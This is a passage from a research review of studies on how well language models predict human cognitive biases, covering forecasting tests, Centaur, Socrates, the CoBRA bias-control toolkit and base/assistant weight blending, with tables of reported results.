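Zhang and colleagues then compared the full range of answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the models' answers would have to move to match the human distribution. Even the best models were often far off, mainly because their answers were too similar to each other. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four experiments. Asking it to explain its reasoning first mostly changed its average answer and had little effect on the spread.

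The forecasting experiment shows how easily a model can pass a test of direction. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each forecast responded to the latest error, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adjusting fully:

| | Stable demand | Unstable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Any value above 0 under stable demand counts as overreaction, and any value below 0.94 under unstable demand counts as underreaction. GPT-4 therefore showed both human biases, but so would a forecaster who always used 0.3. People overreacted a lot and underreacted slightly, while GPT-4 did the reverse.

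### Recitation or understanding

Perhaps an assistant model keeps its ability to predict human errors through post-training and only needs the right prompt. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys fit this explanation, as do the two framing effects that came close to their human size when Pilli and Nallur named the biases. But a model could reproduce biases described in textbooks without being able to predict when they occur. That would explain why GPT-4.1 showed a large framing effect in the restaurant problem, and why simulated effects in HumanStudy-Bench were often too large. Pilli and Nallur acknowledge that their models may have been matching patterns from well-known experiments.

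One way to tell these explanations apart is to test the model on findings that cannot have been in its training data. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. Many of the experiments appeared only after GPT-4's training data ended. *AI Forecasting*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, describes a working-paper version with slightly different data, in which the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters, and its accuracy stayed high on unpublished studies.

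This is the best evidence against pure recitation, because GPT-4 could not have memorised those results. But the archive covers survey experiments in general, not cognitive biases in particular, and a model may predict more easily that an argument will persuade people than that an irrelevant number will sway them. A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted effects were the right size.

Another approach is to change the situation so that the bias disappears or reverses. A model that only recites known findings would still predict the bias. Adding mental load is one such change, and GPT-4.1 only partly reproduced its effects. Zhang and colleagues' queueing experiment uses another, though it concerns inference more than bias. Its buyers can't judge a product's quality but can see how long the wait is. If some other customers know the quality, a short wait is a bad sign, like an empty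 restaurant, and a long wait is a good one. No model reproduced both effects. When informed customers might be present, GPT-4's rate of buying at a one-week wait fell from 100% to 12%, but it did not treat long waits as a good sign. DeepSeek-V3's rate at three weeks rose from 1% to 89%, but it bought almost every time when the wait was short.

How strongly models show a bias may also depend on how obvious the wording makes it. Sun and colleagues again had models make their own choices. The models chose the premium product 248% more often when the purchase was described as a special treat than when it was described as ordinary. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised the rate by only 36%, although similar changes in payment have substantial effects on people.

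*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) proposes a related test using the St Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected value that people will pay only a limited amount to play. A model can give a human-looking bid without evaluating the risk as people do, so the test changes the game's structure and checks whether the model's bids remain coherent.

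The best test would use unpublished findings in which a change to the task largely removes a bias. Well-known examples, such as the truthful partner who reduced conformity in Asch's experiment, may be in a model's training data. Researchers would have to run a new experiment in which, say, a frame moves people's choices by 40 percentage points in one version of a story and by 5 in another. They would then ask the model to predict the percentages in both versions without naming the bias. A model that only repeats what it has learned about the bias would predict a similar effect in both, while one that treats people as rational would predict almost none in either. Neither the conversational studies nor HumanStudy-Bench asked for percentages, so the models might predict these biases better than they act them out.

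## Training on human data and setting the degree of bias

When prompting an assistant doesn't produce realistic human errors, developers can train a model on records of what people did. This is the reverse of debiasing, and the worry is that a model trained to predict human errors will start making them in its own answers.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a set of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made over 10 million choices. They used LoRA, adding and training new weights equal in number to 0.15% of the original ones. During training, they scored the model only on how well it predicted the participants' responses, not the instructions around them.

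The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. On these people's choices, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for particular tasks. In other words, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur also did better on experiments that differed from its training data:

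| What was new | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| The structure (three options instead of two) | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.92 | 1.65 |

In their later work on Psych-201, Binz and colleagues again tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data and found an average gain in accuracy of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Ordinary instruction tuning had lowered accuracy by d = 0.11. Post-training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people.

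Centaur did less well on SimBench, where Hu and colleagues found that it scored 8.54, higher than the base model but about half the 16.56 of the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. The instruction-tuned model did best on questions where people mostly agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to predict divided answers. Psych-101 consists largely of experiments on learning and decision-making, whereas much of SimBench consists of surveys and questionnaires. SimBench also had instruction-tuned models give percentages, whereas Centaur was trained to give one participant's next response. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that human data is a poor way to learn about biases.

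Centaur's own answers are hard to identify because its training never distinguished between what is correct and what a participant would do. Binz and colleagues report that its scores on standard tests of ability stayed stable and sometimes improved, while its behaviour on a set of psychological tasks became more like people's. Neither result shows how much framing or anchoring would change its answers.

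A model trained on human errors doesn't have to repeat all of them. When every model in Hou's card-sorting test took its most probable option, Minitaur, the smaller version of Centaur, sorted best. This way of choosing removes mistakes that only a minority of people make, but it magnifies a bias that most people share. Even a model that predicted people perfectly would double the framing effect in the disease problem if it always took the most probable option.

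### Prediction without explanation

Critics dispute the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The paper adds that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people produced it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs can't show whether a system thinks as they do, and that Centaur's proponents assume functionalism (roughly, the view that a mind is defined by what it does) without defending it.

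The original Centaur paper partly answers the criticism that the method could fit any data. In a study based on four economic games, Centaur was 64% accurate at predicting human responses but only 35% accurate for an artificial agent with matching statistics, so the trained model is to some extent specific to people. But the critics were objecting to the method, which might have fitted the artificial agent equally well if the researchers had trained the model on its responses.

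Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activations predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, though similar activity doesn't show that the model and the brain work the same way. They say the next step is to turn the model into a theory of cognition.

An adviser who needs a forecast doesn't need a theory if the forecast is accurate. The criticism still matters when patterns in the training data don't hold in a new situation, so Centaur's results on unfamiliar tasks are more reassuring than its results on new participants.

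### Socrates

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses data closer to that of a framing experiment. In many of its source studies, different groups of Americans read different messages and then answered the same question. The dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. The model has to predict each response from the participant's demographic details, the message and the question.

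The researchers trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. They converted every answer scale to run from 0 to 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers. Individual accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale.

| Model | Distance from human answers | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
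| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning before it answers | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| Socrates-Qwen-14B | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Even guess across the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |

Socrates-Qwen-14B came 26% closer to the human answers than the model it started from and 13% closer than GPT-4o. The gains are smaller against stronger baselines. The starting model was no better than a uniform guess, and letting it reason without any training produced almost three-quarters of the 26% improvement. GPT-4o with five examples was only about 7% further from the human answers than Socrates.

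Individual accuracy fell because a model that reproduces the spread of human answers makes larger errors in predicting individuals than a model that always predicts near the middle. A different training method, which contrasted different people's answers to the same question, raised accuracy to 74.0% but reduced the distance only to 0.181.

Kolluri and colleagues started with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, although they call it a base model. This makes their result more useful here, because it shows that human data can improve the forecasts of a model that is already an assistant.

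Training helped most when the model had already seen other conditions from the same study. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on three-quarters of the conditions in a group of experiments and tested it on the rest. The distance between the model's answers and the human answers fell from 0.219 to 0.063, which is less than the 0.090 between the human answers and random resamples of them. An official who uses polls on several wordings of a referendum question to predict the effect of another wording faces a similar task. However, if the conditions barely changed people's answers, a model could score well by repeating the answers from the conditions it had seen, so the distance alone doesn't show that the model predicted the effect of a new condition.

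Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on human responses, using prompts that told it to pretend to be the person described, so the training data marked each response as somebody else's. That might protect the model's own judgment, but they did not measure whether training changed the model's own answers. That would require testing it for bias before and after training.

### Choosing a level of bias

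Debiasing usually aims for as little bias as possible, but *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) lets the user choose how much bias an agent has. The toolkit is for researchers who simulate groups of people and might need one agent that is easily swayed by a majority and another that isn't.

Describing a character in the prompt didn't give enough control over the degree of bias. Four models were told to play either a pharmacy shopkeeper or an economics professor, and the professor was expected to be less affected by framing. In three of the models, the change of profession made no meaningful difference. This is mild evidence against the simulator account, under which a new character should bring new biases, although the two descriptions were otherwise almost identical.

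CoBRA measures bias with multiple-choice questions adapted from classic experiments. Each has five answers, ordered from most to least biased:

index = 4P₁ + 3P₂ + 2P₃ + P₄, averaged over all versions of the question

Here P₁ is the probability that the agent gives the most biased answer, P₂ the next most biased, and so on. An agent that gives the five answers, from most to least biased, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5% scores 2.95 out of 4. The user sets a target score, such as 2.6, and the toolkit adjusts and remeasures the agent until its score reaches the target.

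It can adjust the agent through a prompt that states the bias as a percentage, through a steering vector, or by changing the weights. To change the weights, the researchers train one copy of the model on biased answers and another on answers that resist the bias, then compute

new weights = original weights + λ × (biased copy − resistant copy)

A positive λ strengthens the bias, a negative one weakens it, and zero restores the original model.

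Liu and colleagues tested four biases, including framing and the bandwagon effect but not anchoring. In four open models, stronger bias settings nearly always produced higher bias scores. The average rank correlation between setting and score ranged from 0.86 for prompts to 0.94 for the better steering method. Prompts produced the widest range of bias, but the bias changed in uneven jumps.

The settings also carried over between experiments. When the researchers calibrated agents on a question about insurance and then gave them the disease problem, the agents stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.96. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a setting that matches people on insurance could still be far off on the disease problem.

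CoBRA also changes the disease problem. It shows the agent "Will save 200 people" and "Will result in 400 people dying" side by side and has it say which programme it prefers. It leaves out the gamble and doesn't compare agents that saw different frames. The index therefore measures attraction to positive wording, which may not predict how much a change of frame would alter a choice. CoBRA's version of Asch's experiment has a similar weakness. The agent says whether it agrees with a claim that everyone else in the room accepts, but CoBRA doesn't subtract how much the agent would have agreed anyway.

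CoBRA's main limitation as a forecaster is that the user must supply the target degree of bias. To build an agent that responds to wording as strongly as voters do, for example, the user must already know how strongly voters respond. CoBRA also controls only one bias at a time, and its two more precise methods require access to the model's weights or activations. Liu and colleagues tested how well they could control the biases but didn't test whether the agents kept their general abilities, which strong steering damaged in *CogBias*.

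### Blending a base model with an assistant

If base models predict divided populations better and assistants follow instructions better, a mixture of the two might do both. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, made such mixtures by averaging the weights. In the simplest version,

blended weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × post-trained weights

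Their main results use a variant that follows a curve between the two models instead of a straight line. Neither version needs any training.

On SimBench, the best blend scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the post-trained one. Blending also reduced overconfidence, which greatly worsens post-trained models' predictions on questions that divide people. On difficult science questions, a blend of Llama 3.1 8B with λ = 0.7 had an average gap of 0.065 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.320 for the post-trained model. It also answered slightly more questions correctly than either the base or the post-trained model.

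The SimBench gain over the post-trained model is only 2.2 points, and picking the best of several blends may have inflated it. Blends closer to the base model also follow instructions less well and produce more toxic text.

Blending a post-trained model with its base model could also partly restore biases that post-training had removed, or reduce biases it had added, such as the tendency to answer "no" in moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues focused on accuracy and calibration, which can't show which of these happens. A blend uses the same λ for every question, so any bias that returned would affect the model's advice as well as its forecasts.

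### One model with two modes, or two models

A single model could have two modes, with the question determining which one it uses. Developers would train it on correct answers when a prompt asks for the height of the tallest redwood, and on real visitors' guesses when a prompt asks what visitors would say. Neither Centaur nor Socrates tests this design, because researchers trained both only to give participants' responses. If it worked, it would show directly that one model can be unbiased and still predict biased people. But the modes could leak into each other, as the Assistant's preferences seemed to do in the coin-flip experiment.

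Removable weights would keep biases learned for forecasting from leaking into advice. Setting Centaur's added weights to zero restores the underlying Llama model. A developer could attach similar weights to a debiased assistant and switch them on for forecasts and off for advice. The advice would stay the same because the assistant's original weights would not change. The developer would need human data to train the added weights, and the system would need a way to decide when to use them. To help a doctor explain an operation, for example, the system would have to make the forecast with the added weights on, then pass it to the assistant with them off.

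Centaur shows that training a small set of added weights can improve predictions of people, but it started from an ordinary base model, not a debiased assistant. Even if the method worked on a debiased assistant, the added weights might have relearned from new data what debiasing had erased. Researchers could test this by adding identical sets of weights to the assistant before and after debiasing, then training both sets on human data. If the debiased version needed more data to reach the same accuracy, debiasing had probably removed something useful for predicting people.

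Using two models avoids the problem of shared weights, because debiasing the assistant couldn't harm the predictor. A rational assistant could send both wordings of a referendum question to a separate predictor, such as Socrates, and use the predicted votes in its advice. But the assistant would be getting its predictions from another model, so this arrangement doesn't show that a debiased model can predict biased people itself.

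The assistant would still need to understand people well enough to recognize when to consult the predictor. If it expected people to be as rational as GPT-4o did, it might not consult the predictor at all. The forecast could sway the assistant's own judgment, as the abstracts about loss aversion did in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments. Running a second model also costs more.

For some decisions, a formula could replace the second model. Binz and colleagues studied people choosing between two products that four experts had rated. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but an existing explanation did not, and used them to improve the explanation. According to the resulting formula, people balance the number of positive ratings against the opinions of the more reliable experts. The formula fitted the choices about as well as Centaur, and an assistant could apply it without running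 Centaur. But researchers would have to work out a new formula for each kind of decision.
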